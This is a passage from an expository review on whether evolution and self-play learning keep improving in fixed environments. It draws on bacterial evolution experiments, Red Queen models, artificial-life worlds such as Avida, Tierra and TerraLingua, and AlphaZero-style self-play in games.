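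The experiment is therefore good evidence against the strong claim that adaptation stalls without outside change, at least over 60,000 generations. It provides less evidence about the weaker claim that growth requires responsive change, because each organism in the population always lives among others that are also evolving. The gains seem to come mainly from better use of the flask's constant features, though.

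### Fitter bacteria, fewer cells

A population can keep getting fitter indefinitely without growing any faster. Kokko (2021) points out in *The stagnation paradox* that natural selection is supposed to raise average fitness, and that biologists often equate fitness with population growth. Together, these ideas imply that sharks and ginkgoes multiplied far more slowly in the Triassic, 200 million years ago, than they do today, which nobody believes.

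Kokko resolves the paradox with an example in which an environment supports exactly two million individuals. Half of them belong to an ancestral type and half to an evolved type that is 70% fitter, in the sense that its numbers grow by 1.7 times the factor by which the ancestor's do. After one round there are 1,259,260 evolved individuals and 740,740 ancestral ones. The ancestral type eventually disappears. From then on each evolved individual leaves one descendant on average, just as each ancestral individual did before the newcomers arrived. In symbols, with W and W′ for the average fitness of the old and new types, and E and E′ for the environments in which each type predominates, the total change is

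W′(E′) − W(E) = [W′(E) − W(E)] + [W′(E′) − W′(E)]

The first bracket is the new type's advantage in the old environment, which natural selection makes positive. The second is the new type's loss once it is surrounded by its own kind, which the geneticist Ronald Fisher called the deterioration of the environment. In Kokko's example the two brackets cancel out. The same cancellation occurs for a self-play learner that always scores about even against its current copy.

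In Lenski's experiment, the frozen strains provide a fixed opponent, but tests against them measure only how well bacteria compete. Kokko quotes an earlier report from the experiment that evolved populations produce fewer cells than the ancestor when each grows alone. The evolved cells are larger, and they outnumber the ancestor's only when the two share a flask. Kokko concludes that a newer strain need not grow faster by itself, but the number of cells at the end of the day doesn't measure the speed of growth. Bacteria may start growing sooner and divide faster, yet end up with fewer cells because each cell uses more sugar. So the experiment shows lasting improvement at competing for glucose, but the bacteria got worse by another reasonable measure, the number of cells produced per flask.

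The choice of statistic might also have created the upward trend. Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, compared two ways of calculating relative fitness from the same competition. Let M be the natural logarithm of the factor by which the evolved strain multiplies in a day, and A the same quantity for the ancestor. Then

- fitness per generation = M/A − 1
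- fitness per cycle (here, per day) = M − A

Lenski's group measures a strain's fitness as M/A, where M is the strain's growth over a cycle and A is the ancestor's growth in the same flask. This equals the strain's advantage per generation, (M − A)/A, plus 1. Advantage per generation and advantage per cycle, M − A, can rank strains differently. A strain with M = 5 in a flask where A = 3 has an advantage of 0.67 per generation and 2 per cycle. Another with M = 3.5 and A = 2 has a larger advantage per generation (0.75) but a smaller one per cycle (1.5). The ancestor's growth can differ between flasks because a wasteful competitor uses up the sugar sooner.

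Fink and Manhart simulated a population whose growth rate reached a maximum while each cell needed more and more sugar. Fitness per cycle levelled off early, but fitness per generation kept rising because the ancestor had less and less time to grow in the shared flask. If this had happened in the real experiment, the case against a plateau would have depended on which fitness measure was used. But when they re-analysed the competitions between the twelve populations and their ancestor, they found the same long-term trend with both measures. The two measures gave different rankings of the populations at almost every time point, and a different fittest population overall. The trend is therefore more reliable than comparisons between populations, such as the one involving Ara+1.

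### Eating citrate

The most dramatic change in the experiment, which the 2015 measurements do not include, came after more than 30,000 generations, when one population evolved the ability to eat citrate. The medium has always contained citrate to bind metals, but the ancestor could not eat it under these conditions. Blount, Borland and Lenski reported in 2008 that when they restarted this population from frozen samples, the ability re-evolved more often from later samples than from early ones. Earlier mutations had apparently made the final step easier.

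The citrate had been in the flask since the first day, and the population became able to use it without any outside change. A population in a fixed environment can thus appear to be levelling off while a large resource remains unused, so it is risky to infer from slowing progress that there is nothing left to learn.

The event is weaker evidence for endless innovation. It happened in only one of twelve populations, and a food source can be discovered only once. The opportunity also depended on people having added citrate to the medium for another purpose. Because eating citrate strongly affects the other bacteria in the flask, Lenski and colleagues could not use their standard competitions to place this population on either curve.

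### The Red Queen

In the wild, most of a species' environment consists of other evolving species. In 1973 the palaeontologist Leigh Van Valen proposed that this alone could keep evolution going. He named the idea after the Red Queen in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run to stay in the same place. He wrote, "The Red Queen does not need changes in the physical environment" (quoted in Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues, 2014, *Running with the Red Queen*). When one species adapts, it makes life harder for others, which adapt in turn. The theory therefore predicts endless change with no average gain in relative fitness. Van Valen wanted to explain why a group's risk of extinction seemed not to depend on its age. The fossil evidence for that pattern has since come into question, but the proposed mechanism remains influential.

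Stenseth and Maynard Smith showed in 1984 that the mechanism does not guarantee its result. Their model tracks each species' lag load, which measures how far the species falls short of the best type possible in its current surroundings. A species reduces its lag by evolving, but its evolution increases the lag of others. A stripped-down version with two identical species shows what is at stake. If each has lag L, removes it at rate aL and receives new lag at rate bL from the other's evolution, then

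dL/dt = (b − a)L

When b is smaller than a, the lag shrinks towards zero and evolution stops. When the two are equal, the lag stays constant and both species keep evolving forever, as Van Valen imagined. When b is larger, both species fall further behind, and at least one eventually dies out. The full model has many species, and the number of species can change. It allows either continued evolution or stasis in a constant physical environment. Wortel, Peters and Stenseth (2019) write in *Coupled Fast and Slow Feedbacks Lead to Continual Evolution* that the model did not establish which ecological conditions lead to which outcome.

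Nordbotten and Stenseth (2016) found that competition tends to end in stasis when it is symmetric, meaning that each species affects the other equally, and that asymmetry favours continued evolution. Mahadevan and Fisher explain why with a model of many strains that share a set of resources. Each strain has one list of numbers for how fast it consumes each resource and another for how much each resource helps it grow. If the lists match exactly, the interactions are symmetric, and evolution always increases a single overall quantity, even though the strains interact. If the lists differ at all, no such quantity exists in general. New strains enter one at a time, and after an initial period they continue to succeed at a steady rate while older ones keep dying out.

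Asymmetry isn't always enough to keep evolution from slowing. In another family of models, where strains affect one another directly rather than through resources, Mahadevan and Fisher found that evolution kept slowing when asymmetry was weak, with a handful of strains making up much of the community.

Brockhurst and colleagues appear to say the opposite when they write that Red Queen dynamics are more likely if selection is roughly *symmetrical*, but they mean that both sides are under similarly strong pressure to adapt. A rabbit is under more pressure than the fox chasing it, because the rabbit could lose its life and the fox only a meal. Parasites and hosts often face more equal stakes, even though their effects on each other are highly asymmetric, since the parasite benefits and the host suffers.

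### Endless change without endless improvement

Even when evolution continues, it may repeat the same changes. In *Red Queen Evolution by Cycles of Evolutionary Branching and Extinction*, Kisdi, Jacobs and Geritz (2001) observe that most traits have limits, so Red Queen dynamics are usually cyclical. In the cycles they study, a population splits into two types, one dies out, and the survivor evolves back to the point where the split occurred.

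Wortel and colleagues proved that a cycle can arise from one fast feedback and one slow one. Suppose an animal has two types, each living on a different plant. Each type does better when it is common, for example because mates are easier to find. Only the first plant can develop defences, which build up slowly while the first type is common. Eventually the defences make that plant a poor choice, and the second type quickly takes over. The defences then fade and the first type returns. Occasional mutations keep either type from disappearing. In one simulation the cycle continued indefinitely, but when mutation and the plant's response were both 200 times faster, the population settled into a stable mixture and evolution stopped. Whether a responsive environment keeps evolution going can therefore depend on how quickly it responds.

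Arms races look more like growth, since each side has to exceed the other's latest level of attack or defence. Researchers have recreated them in software with digital hosts and parasites. Brockhurst and colleagues describe a laboratory arms race between the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and a virus that infects it. At first, the bacteria became resistant to more and more viruses, and the viruses could infect more and more bacteria. But greater resistance also reduced the bacteria's fitness, until they could not evolve any more of it. After that, new types of bacteria and virus kept replacing old ones, but neither resistance nor infectivity increased any further. In soil, where nutrients are scarce and resistance reduces fitness more, the same two species showed this fluctuation from the start, without an arms race.

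## Which kinds of change drive complexity in artificial life?

In software, researchers can stop one species from evolving while another continues to evolve, which is hard to do with living organisms in a flask. *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (Zaman, Meyer and colleagues, 2014) used this approach in Avida, a simulated world of small computer programs that copy themselves. Copying errors act as mutations, and programs that copy themselves faster leave more descendants.

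A program in Avida needs processor time to run its instructions. The hosts in this experiment got this time from a resource that flowed into the world at a constant rate, and a host could take up the resource only by performing at least one of nine logic functions. The programs have a single built-in logic operation, NAND, so the number of NANDs a function requires is an objective measure of its complexity. NOT, one of the simplest functions, flips a binary digit and requires one NAND. EQU, the hardest, checks whether two digits match and requires five. Even the shortest program for EQU needs nearly 20 instructions that work together precisely. All nine functions gave access to the same resource, and the harder ones gave no more of it.

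Parasites, like their hosts, are programs. A parasite can infect a host if they share at least one function, and it then takes 80% of the host's processor time. A host can escape by switching to a function that the parasites around it cannot perform.

### Freezing and replaying the parasites

Every run in the main experiments lasted 500,000 time steps, or about 8,000 generations at the ancestor's rate of reproduction, and began with hosts that could perform only the logic function NOT. Zaman and colleagues scored each host by the hardest function it could perform and averaged the scores over the population.

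| Treatment | What the parasites did | Complexity of hosts at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | There were none | Slightly above the ancestor |
| Coevolution | Evolved along with the hosts | Highest |
| Cured | Evolved with the hosts until the researchers removed them halfway | Below coevolution, above alone |
| Frozen | Kept the mix of types from the midpoint of a coevolution run | Below coevolution, above alone |
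| Replayed | Changed on the schedule recorded in a coevolution run | Below coevolution, above alone |

EQU evolved in 17 of the 50 populations that coevolved with parasites and in none of the 50 that evolved alone. The hosts without parasites became a little more complex, which Zaman and colleagues attribute to a random walk with a lower limit. Nothing simpler than the ancestor could survive, so chance could only raise the average.

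The frozen and replayed treatments are the most useful for the dispute about changing environments. Frozen parasites are varied but never adapt, so the hosts face a rich but stationary problem. Replayed parasites change regardless of what the hosts do, so the change comes from outside. The parasites respond to the hosts' progress only in the coevolution treatment. The hosts evolved further with frozen or replayed parasites than with none, so a richer fixed world and outside change both had some effect, but responsive change had a much larger effect.

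The replay result is hard to interpret because the hosts drove the parasites extinct in 30 of the replay runs, compared with 12 of the coevolution runs, and then evolved alone. The replay average therefore includes many populations that had no parasites for part of the run. The missing feedback partly caused these extinctions, because scripted parasites cannot adapt when hosts evolve in a direction the script does not cover. The frozen parasites died out in only 3 of 49 runs, so their comparison with coevolution is less affected by extinction. That comparison is still imperfect, because the hosts met a mature parasite population almost at once, while coevolving hosts met simple parasites first and advanced ones later.

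An earlier Avida study, led by Lenski, had no parasites but gave organisms extra processor time for each function they performed, with more for the harder ones. EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations, compared with 17 under coevolution, a difference small enough to be chance. A fixed environment with well-graded rewards therefore did about as well as coevolution, so parasites were not the only route to EQU. Without anyone designing it, the parasites supplied the series of intermediate steps that Lenski's group had written into the rewards by hand.

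### Why the hosts did not go round in circles

In Avida, infection depends only on whether host and parasite share a function, so no function protects a host against all simpler parasites. An arms race alone may therefore not explain the coevolution result, because a population could alternate forever between NOT and another easy function, with the parasites always one step behind. In fact, the first new function that hosts evolved was nearly always the other one that, like NOT, needs a single NAND.

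Zaman and colleagues attribute the later growth to what they call the parasites' memory. Individual parasites often evolved to perform four or five functions, including ones that few hosts still used, and different parasites covered different sets. A host that returned to an old function would still run into parasites that could infect it. The safest functions were those that hosts had not yet tried, and these tended to be harder. Most hosts still performed only one function, because each extra one would have exposed them to more parasites.

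The researchers tested this explanation by removing the populations. In the challenge experiment, they picked one mutant host that resisted the current parasite, then one mutant parasite that could infect that host, and repeated this for 50 rounds. Hosts and parasites still adapted to each other, but there was no longer a varied population of parasites that could block a return to old functions. The hosts ended up no more complex than those that had evolved without parasites, so responsive change was not enough when it came only from the latest opponent. This result comes from the 56 of 100 series that completed all 50 rounds, though the unfinished ones looked much the same.

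Coevolution also changed how easily the hosts could adapt. Zaman and colleagues took the most common host from each population at the end of the run and tested every possible single mutation. Mutations that switched the host from one function to another were more than ten times as common in hosts that had lived with parasites. The difference shrank but remained when the researchers compared pairs of hosts that performed identical functions, so complexity alone did not explain it.

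These results don't show that coevolution produces endless growth in complexity. The environment offers nine functions, and no host can score higher than EQU's five NANDs. The hosts also seem to have settled below that limit. When Zaman and colleagues started runs with hosts and parasites that could already perform EQU, average complexity fell quickly as the hosts escaped the parasites by evolving simpler functions, then levelled off at about the same level as in the runs that started with NOT. Parasites raised the level at which the hosts settled, but the experiment cannot show whether complexity would have kept rising with a longer list of functions.

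Parasites had already proved useful in engineering. In *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, Hillis (1990) evolved sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put a list in order. His parasites were test lists that scored well when the networks sorted them wrongly. The parasites kept the search from getting stuck at local maxima, which are mediocre designs that no small change improves.

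### Goals that share their parts

Outside change did little for the hosts in Avida, but it can do much more when successive challenges have something in common. In *Varying environments can speed up evolution*, Kashtan, Noor and Alon (2007) compared evolution towards a constant goal with evolution towards goals that switch every so often. They called the goals "modularly varying" if each combined the same sub-problems in a different way.

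Logic circuits provide an example. Let XOR be the function that outputs 1 when its two inputs differ. A population of circuits with four inputs might alternate every 20 generations between these two goals:

- (x XOR y) AND (w XOR z)
- (x XOR y) OR (w XOR z)

Both goals require the same two XORs and differ only in the final step. Under a constant goal, evolution typically produces a compact, tangled circuit of about 10 NAND gates. Under the alternating goals, the circuit typically has about 11 gates in three separate parts. Two of the parts each compute an XOR, and a few mutations can rewire the third from AND to OR.

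The alternating populations also reach the goal in fewer generations, even though they spend part of their time working on something else. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, summarise the earlier simulations with a formula. If T is the median number of generations that a population needs under a constant goal, and S is the factor by which switching shortens it, then S grows roughly as

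S ∝ T^0.7

with an uncertainty of 0.1 in the exponent. For a goal that takes ten times as long when held constant, the speedup is about five times as large, since 10^0.7 ≈ 5. Under switching, such a goal takes only about twice as long. The benefit therefore grows with difficulty.

Change without this shared structure did not have the same effect. When the goals were random, populations usually became "confused", in the researchers' word, and rarely reached a solution any faster.

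The 2009 model shows in miniature how alternating goals can help. An evolving structure turns two input numbers into two outputs. Its first output is a times the first input plus b times the second, and evolution adjusts a and b. Under goal 1 the inputs are (1, 1) and the first output should be 1, so any pair with a + b = 1 will do. Under goal 2 the inputs are (1, −1) and the first output should again be 1, which requires a − b = 1. Fitness falls with the squared error and, slightly, with the size of the numbers, which represents the cost of building the structure. Leaving out a constant, the fitness under goal 1 is

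F = −(a + b − 1)² − ε(a² + b²)

where ε is small. Kashtan and colleagues assume that evolution moves uphill, and faster where the slope is steeper. Under goal 1 alone, the population rushes towards the line a + b = 1 at a rate of 4 + 2ε. It then creeps along the line towards the cheapest solution, a = b = ½, at a rate of only 2ε. For ε = 0.01 the two rates are 4.02 and 0.02, so the second stage is about 200 times slower.

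If the goals alternate very quickly, evolution in effect climbs the average of the two fitness functions. This average is steep in every direction, with a rate of 2 + 2ε, or 2.02. The population soon gets close to a = 1, b = 0, where the two lines cross. This is the modular solution, in which the first output depends only on the first input. If one goal then becomes permanent, the population drifts back to a = ½, b = ½.

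The example supports changing environments less than it first appears to. Under the constant goal, the structure already gives almost the right output once the population reaches the line, and the slow stage only makes the structure more economical. If rapid switching is equivalent to averaging, a fixed environment that scored both goals together would work just as well. The benefit in this case comes from having two related goals, whether or not they alternate. In the logic circuits, however, the AND goal and the OR goal require different outputs for 8 of the 16 possible inputs. No single circuit can satisfy both, so scoring them together would reward a compromise.

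### Preparing for goals that have not come up yet

*Facilitated Variation* (Parter, Kashtan and Alon, 2008) tested for readiness for an unknown goal, as distinct from faster progress on a known one, using logic circuits and simulated RNA molecules. The RNA molecules had to fold into particular shapes, which shared a set of structural parts, such as loops that could be open or closed.

Within a few thousand generations of switching goals, populations could adapt almost immediately to an earlier goal, often in one generation and usually with one or two mutations. Populations from a constant environment needed about a dozen times as many generations to adapt when their goal changed. The genomes of the switching populations had developed a few positions where a single mutation could turn one prepared structure into another.

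Parter and colleagues then introduced goals that neither kind of population had seen. In some of these tests they mixed equal numbers of genomes from constant and from switching environments and recorded whose descendants took over:

| New goal | Model | Share of contests won by genomes from switching environments |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar parts in a new combination | RNA | About 68% |
| Familiar parts in a new combination | Circuits | About 75% |
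| One part entirely new | Circuits | About 70% |
| Random goal | Circuits | About half |

Switching had made the genomes better at adapting to goals with the same structure as the old ones, but not at adapting in general, since they had no advantage on random goals. In the RNA model, even a single new part removed any significant advantage.

How often the goal switches also matters. If it switches very rarely, the population experiences a series of constant environments and adapts to each in turn. If it switches too fast, the population has no time to adapt to the goals at all. Parter and colleagues found that the useful range between these extremes covered several orders of magnitude, so the rate did not need careful tuning. The adaptable circuits usually had more gates than the best circuit for the current goal. Once the goal stopped changing, this adaptability declined within a few tens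 of generations if there was even slight selection for smaller circuits.

This last result is some of the best evidence that a benefit can depend on continued change. However, the benefit is the ability to adapt quickly, which a population has no use for if its goal never changes again. Such a population can become more compact without doing worse at its current task.

Guttenberg (2021), in *Evolutionary rates of information gain and decay in fluctuating environments*, treats evolution as a process by which a population gains information about its environment. He asks whether the rates at which the population gains and loses that information can predict, in general, when fluctuations will help. In the literature he reviews, fluctuations can speed up adaptation and even raise the highest fitness a population can reach, but a succession of sufficiently unrelated environments can interfere with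 adaptation.

### Worlds that run out of novelty

People chose the goals for the logic circuits and Avida's hosts. Many artificial-life researchers have hoped to do without chosen goals by building a world in which organisms keep evolving new behaviors. One of the best-known attempts is Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray built in the early 1990s. Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* describes self-copying programs that use processor time as energy and computer memory as material. Their only task is to survive and reproduce.

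At first, Tierra kept generating new kinds of programs. According to the University of Delaware's *Messenger*, Ray's ancestral program had 80 instructions, and evolution soon produced shorter ones that copied themselves faster. The smallest had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast. Parasites appeared, followed by immune hosts and "hyper-parasites" that stole energy. Some hyper-parasites lived in cooperating groups, which cheats then exploited. But runs of Tierra eventually repeated themselves or stopped changing in interesting ways.

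Tierra's physical rules never changed, but its organisms constantly adapted to one another. Standish's *Some Techniques for the Measurement of Complexity in Tierra* contrasts it with the original Avida, whose organisms did not interact directly and needed an external task to keep evolution from stagnating. Yet Tierra's ecology was not enough for lasting growth in complexity. In *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, Standish measured organisms from a run where a program's length gave it no advantage or disadvantage, and found that they grew longer but no more complex.

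Researchers disagree about how to measure ongoing novelty. One approach measures how long innovations persist, on the reasoning that useful ones will stay in a population longer than useless ones. Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998) used three statistics: the diversity of components such as genotypes, the rate at which new components show lasting activity, and the average activity accumulated by existing components. To allow for luck, they compared the evolving world with a "shadow" version in which selection was random. They sorted long-term evolution into three classes, according to whether adaptive activity was absent, bounded or unbounded. They found unbounded growth in the fossil record of the past 550 million years, but not in Echo, an artificial world designed by the computer scientist John Holland.

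The same evidence can support the opposite conclusion if complexity is measured differently. Standish notes that, by several measures, the fossil record shows almost no growth in complexity over those 550 million years after an initial jump. Life on Earth is the standard example of open-ended evolution, so a measure by which it appears to have stalled may be a poor test for software. Alternatively, endless adaptation may not require endless growth in complexity.

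There are three common explanations for why artificial worlds stop producing new complexity. They may allow too few possible organisms, their organisms may interact too simply, or their environments may need changes imposed from outside.

### Making room for larger organisms

The Hash Chemistry models address the shortage of possible organisms. *Hash Chemistry* (Horiguchi and Sayama, 2026) reviews a series of these models and extends the latest one. Each model scores every organism with a hash function, a fixed formula that turns an input of any size into a number that looks random. Organisms can combine into larger ones, which the formula can also score. With 1,000 types of building block, there are a million ordered pairs and a billion ordered triples. Horiguchi and Sayama call this rapid increase in possible organisms a "cardinality leap".

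One early version had no space. It repeatedly picked two organisms at random and replaced the lower-scoring one with the other. Under this unchanging rule, scores kept improving and organisms kept growing. This supports the rival claim that a fixed world can sustain growth if it is rich enough, but the growth here is modest. Scores in these models lie between 0 and 1, so the improvements must become ever smaller. A small change to an organism also gives it an essentially unrelated score, so there is no structure to guide evolution. Larger organisms win because there are more possible large organisms to try. The population also lost most of its diversity.

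Horiguchi and Sayama's newer model places organisms on a square grid, each a connected patch of cells. In its basic form, an organism's score depends only on the organism itself. They added two settings: how far apart competitors could be, and how often two competitors were scored jointly, so that the winner depended on the pairing. They ran 30 simulations for each combination of settings. Limiting the distance between competitors helped organisms grow larger. Joint scoring in around 40% of contests produced the greatest number of different organisms. When all contests used joint scoring, the organisms stayed small and simple. A pattern that beats one rival may lose to the next, as in rock-paper-scissors, so no improvement stays useful for long. Some dependence on the opponent encouraged exploration, but the organisms also needed strengths that worked against every opponent.

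The size of the world strongly affected how large organisms grew. On grids up to about 300 cells across, typical organisms levelled off at two or three cells, even though new patterns kept appearing throughout 20,000 steps. Whether such a run counts as stalled therefore depends on whether one measures the size of organisms or the number of new ones. On somewhat larger grids, single organisms sometimes grew to tens of thousands of cells. Horiguchi and Sayama traced the difference to the grid's edges, which cut off large organisms before they could take over. When they joined opposite edges, runaway growth occurred in 29 of 30 runs, including on small grids.

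Removing a physical limit thus ended a plateau without any change in the rules, but the growth did not make the organisms more sophisticated. One giant organism filled about 65% of the grid and won mainly because it took up so much space that the program kept picking it for contests, and its score had little to do with its success. Horiguchi and Sayama caution that size is a crude measure of complexity and that they ran only ten simulations for most grid sizes.

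### When organisms change their own world

In nature, organisms alter their surroundings, as beavers do with dams, and so create new pressures for their descendants. In *Genesis*, Sharma (2026) tested whether this kind of responsive change keeps complexity rising. The simulated organisms have no fitness function, a formula that would score them against a goal. To survive, they must get enough energy to maintain their genomes, stay within resource limits and compete with others.

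In the first experiment, Sharma phased out a fitness function during 12 runs of 10,000 generations each, and 7 of the runs stayed active without it. She counted a run as active if, typically, at least a tenth of the changes to genomes lasted more than 500 generations. With so few runs, the true rate of staying active could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 82%. In all seven active runs, the organisms' complexity levelled off between 140 and 155 on a scale based on data compression.

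A regulator in these worlds already made the constraints harsher or milder to keep 70% to 90% of the population viable, and a second mechanism brought back old genotypes when novelty ran low. Without either one, over 90% of runs failed. Feedback from the population therefore helped keep evolution going, but it did not make the organisms more complex.

The second experiment let organisms release a long-lasting chemical. Sharma compared ten such runs with ten sham runs, in which organisms incurred the same penalty but released nothing. After 50,000 generations, the complexity of the organisms' actions was 0.068 in both groups, and the complexity of the organisms themselves was zero. Sharma concludes that organism-made change is not enough by itself to get past the earlier plateau. The zeros make this hard to accept as a general result, because the organisms never came near that plateau. Their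 behaviour also did not respond to the chemical, so the experiment mainly shows that changing the environment has no effect if nothing reacts to the change.

Agents that can read avoid this problem. *TerraLingua* (2026), from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, describes a grid world of agents that run on a language model. They gather food, reproduce and die within 100 time steps, but can leave written notes, called artifacts, that others can read and revise. The model never learns during a run, so anything that accumulates must accumulate in the agents' surroundings. Agents wrote food maps, rules for sharing energy and, in one run, a series of commands and counter-manifestos.

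The researchers attribute the stagnation of older artificial worlds to "thin" surroundings that offer little to build on. To test the role of artifacts, they ran a version in which agents could write notes but not see any. The notes scored lower for complexity, at 0.60 compared with 0.68. Chains of notes that built on earlier notes also stayed short, but this is less informative because agents cannot extend a note they cannot see. But populations that could not see notes survived longer on average, about 2,250 steps compared with 1,670.

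Plentiful food came with more novelty but less accumulation. About 1% of notes counted as highly novel when food was plentiful, five times the share in the standard version, where food was scarce. But the longest chain of notes averaged 102 links, compared with 175 in the standard version. In every version, most notes scored zero for novelty.

These figures come from five runs per condition, none longer than 3,000 steps, and language models judged both the novelty of the notes and their ancestry. The model behind the agents was also trained on a great deal of human writing, so a collaboration wiki may be new to the grid world without being new to the model. *TerraLingua* is therefore better evidence that agents can build on lasting records than that they can keep inventing.

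### Does the world itself have to change?

Sharma suspects that worlds with fixed physics may not support open-ended evolution. She plans to let 100 worlds reproduce with varying laws, so that the physics evolves too. This is still a hypothesis, and the plateau she observed could have other explanations. She suggests one, that new structures may need protection from competition until they have had time to improve. Early runs with such protection diverged somewhat from their sham controls, but there were only two, each lasting 500 generations.

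In *Evolving Many Worlds*, Berdica, Foerster and colleagues (2026) have already tried selecting among whole worlds. They used Petri Dish Neural Cellular Automata, a system in which several neural networks compete for territory on a grid. Each network updates a cell based on the state of its neighbours and trains continually to occupy more cells, so every network faces opponents that adapt, much as in self-play. Even so, single worlds often freeze, dissolve into noise or end up under the control of one network. Berdica and colleagues explain that once a pattern becomes dominant, further training tends to reinforce it.

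Their remedy is to evolve 30 worlds side by side. Each round, an algorithm scores every world on how much its behaviour differs from an archive of past behaviours and how different it looks from the other current worlds. Every five rounds, altered copies of high-scoring worlds replace the lowest-scoring quarter. Over 500 rounds, the worlds produced travelling waves, moving clusters and shapes that sent out small copies of themselves, and several networks continued to coexist. Worlds with randomly chosen settings, given the same amount of computing, mostly produced regular cycles.

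Berdica and colleagues call this selection "explicitly non-stationary" because a behaviour that scores well at first scores lower once it is in the archive. But the scoring formula stays the same, and the archive changes only because of what the worlds have done, so this is responsive change in this report's terms. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about change from outside. It suggests that the type of response matters, since a growing penalty for repetition prevented stagnation when adaptive opponents alone did not.

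It is uncertain how much the worlds gained. The average score rose after an initial dip in three independent runs, but the algorithm selects for that same score. The archive also has limited room and discards its oldest entries first, so an old behaviour can later count as new again. A separate measure of complexity, which is zero for both perfect order and pure noise, averaged about 0.21. Berdica and colleagues describe the worlds as settling into a stable state between order and noise, where patterns kept changing at a roughly steady level of complexity.

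## When does self-play in a game with fixed rules keep improving?

Board games are a good test of whether adaptive opponents alone can keep a learner improving, because the rules never change. For the smaller games, programs called solvers play perfectly. When a learner stops improving at one of these games, researchers can compare it with a solver to see whether it had anything left to learn.

### The AlphaZero loop

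Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how AlphaZero learns. It has a single neural network with parameters θ. For any position, the network outputs a list of move probabilities, p, and a prediction of the result, v, which runs from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The parameters start out random, and training then repeats four steps:

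1. Play. The program plays a game against itself, choosing the moves for both sides.
2. Search. Before each move, it simulates many continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly and that it has not yet tried often. The number of times it tried each move gives a second list of probabilities, π.
3. Train. The rules determine the result of the finished game, z, which is −1, 0 or +1. The program then adjusts θ to reduce (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖². The first term pulls the prediction towards the actual result, the second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those from the search, and the third keeps the parameters small.
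4. Replace the opponent. The updated network plays both sides of the next games.

AlphaGo Zero, an earlier program, replaced its self-play opponent with a new network only if the new network won more than 55% of games against the best one so far. AlphaZero has no such test and always uses the latest network. In chess, it passed the rating of Stockfish, a champion conventional program, after four hours of training, with 5,000 specialised chips generating the games. The fully trained version played 100 games against Stockfish and lost none.

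Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, explains that the network plays better with the search than without it, so the network can improve by imitating the moves it makes with the search. Learning stops when the search no longer finds better moves than the network would pick alone. This happens when play is perfect, but it can also happen when the search is too shallow to find the remaining improvements.

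The resulting skill is confined to one game. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning, notes that a network trained on chess cannot play Go well.

### Why the opponent has to keep up

Chess and Go players have Elo ratings, which predict results. If the learner's rating is r and the opponent's is q, the learner's expected score is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((q − r)/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, point out that this curve goes flat when one player is much stronger. The effect of a small improvement on the score is proportional to P(1 − P), which is 0.25 for equal players. If the learner is 400 points ahead, it scores 91% and the effect falls to a third of that. At 800 points it scores 99% and the effect is only about a twenty-fifth. A program that kept playing the beginner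 it used to be would soon win nearly every game, and its results would hardly show whether a new move was any better. A copy of the learner keeps the effect near its maximum.

This is one reason adaptive opponents speed up learning, but it doesn't make them strictly necessary. Balduzzi and colleagues show that if the score were just the difference between the two players' ratings, the learner could train against the same opponent forever, because the best reply would be the same against any opponent.

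The rules of a game also ensure that an opponent's strength is real. Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026) observe in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* that an opponent in a game cannot stay challenging without improving, whereas language models that set each other questions have no such guarantee.

### Rock-paper-scissors

A learner can fail to improve even against an equal opponent. A rock-paper-scissors player that always trains against its latest version cycles endlessly through the three throws. Its exploitability, the average score per round that the best reply earns against it, stays at the maximum of 1.

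Now suppose each new version replies to the average of all earlier throws, a method known as fictitious play. The player starts with rock, so the first reply is paper. Paper is also the best reply to one rock and one paper. Against one rock and two papers, scissors does equally well, and the player switches. If it always switches when there is a tie, the record develops like this:

| Throws so far | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability of the average |
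|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 9 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0.11 |
| 99 | 34 | 32 | 33 | 0.01 |
| 999 | 334 | 332 | 333 | 0.001 |

After n throws, the exploitability of the player's average strategy is 1/n, so the average approaches playing each move a third of the time, which nobody can exploit. The latest throw is as easy to beat as ever. Only the average improves, so the player has to keep its old versions and choose among them at random to benefit.

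Both players face an opponent that changes in response to their progress, but only one of them improves, so an opponent that adapts is not enough to ensure improvement. Avida's hosts had similar trouble when they faced only the latest parasite, rather than a varied population that could still exploit old behaviors.

### Part ladder, part cycle

Most games that people play lie somewhere between a pure contest of strength and rock-paper-scissors. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that every two-player zero-sum game with symmetric roles is a sum of two parts. In the first part, each player has a rating and wins or loses by the difference in ratings. In the second part, which is cyclic, each player's wins and losses cancel out over all opponents.

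For example, suppose A beats B by 3 points, B beats C by 3, and A draws with C. Averaging each player's scores, including a draw against itself, gives ratings of 1 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C. From the ratings alone, we would expect A to beat B by 1, B to beat C by 1, and A to beat C by 2. The actual results are the sum of these margins and a cycle in which A beats B by 2, B beats C by 2, and C beats A by 2. Self-play reliably improves the part of performance that ratings measure, but in the cyclic part, beating the last opponent is no evidence that a player will beat the others.

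Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues proved in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. In their construction, the players use their early moves to signal which strategy they are following, then play so that the winner is the one listed in a prearranged table. The table can assign wins in any pattern, including a single giant cycle. These strategies are too weak for any sensible player to use.

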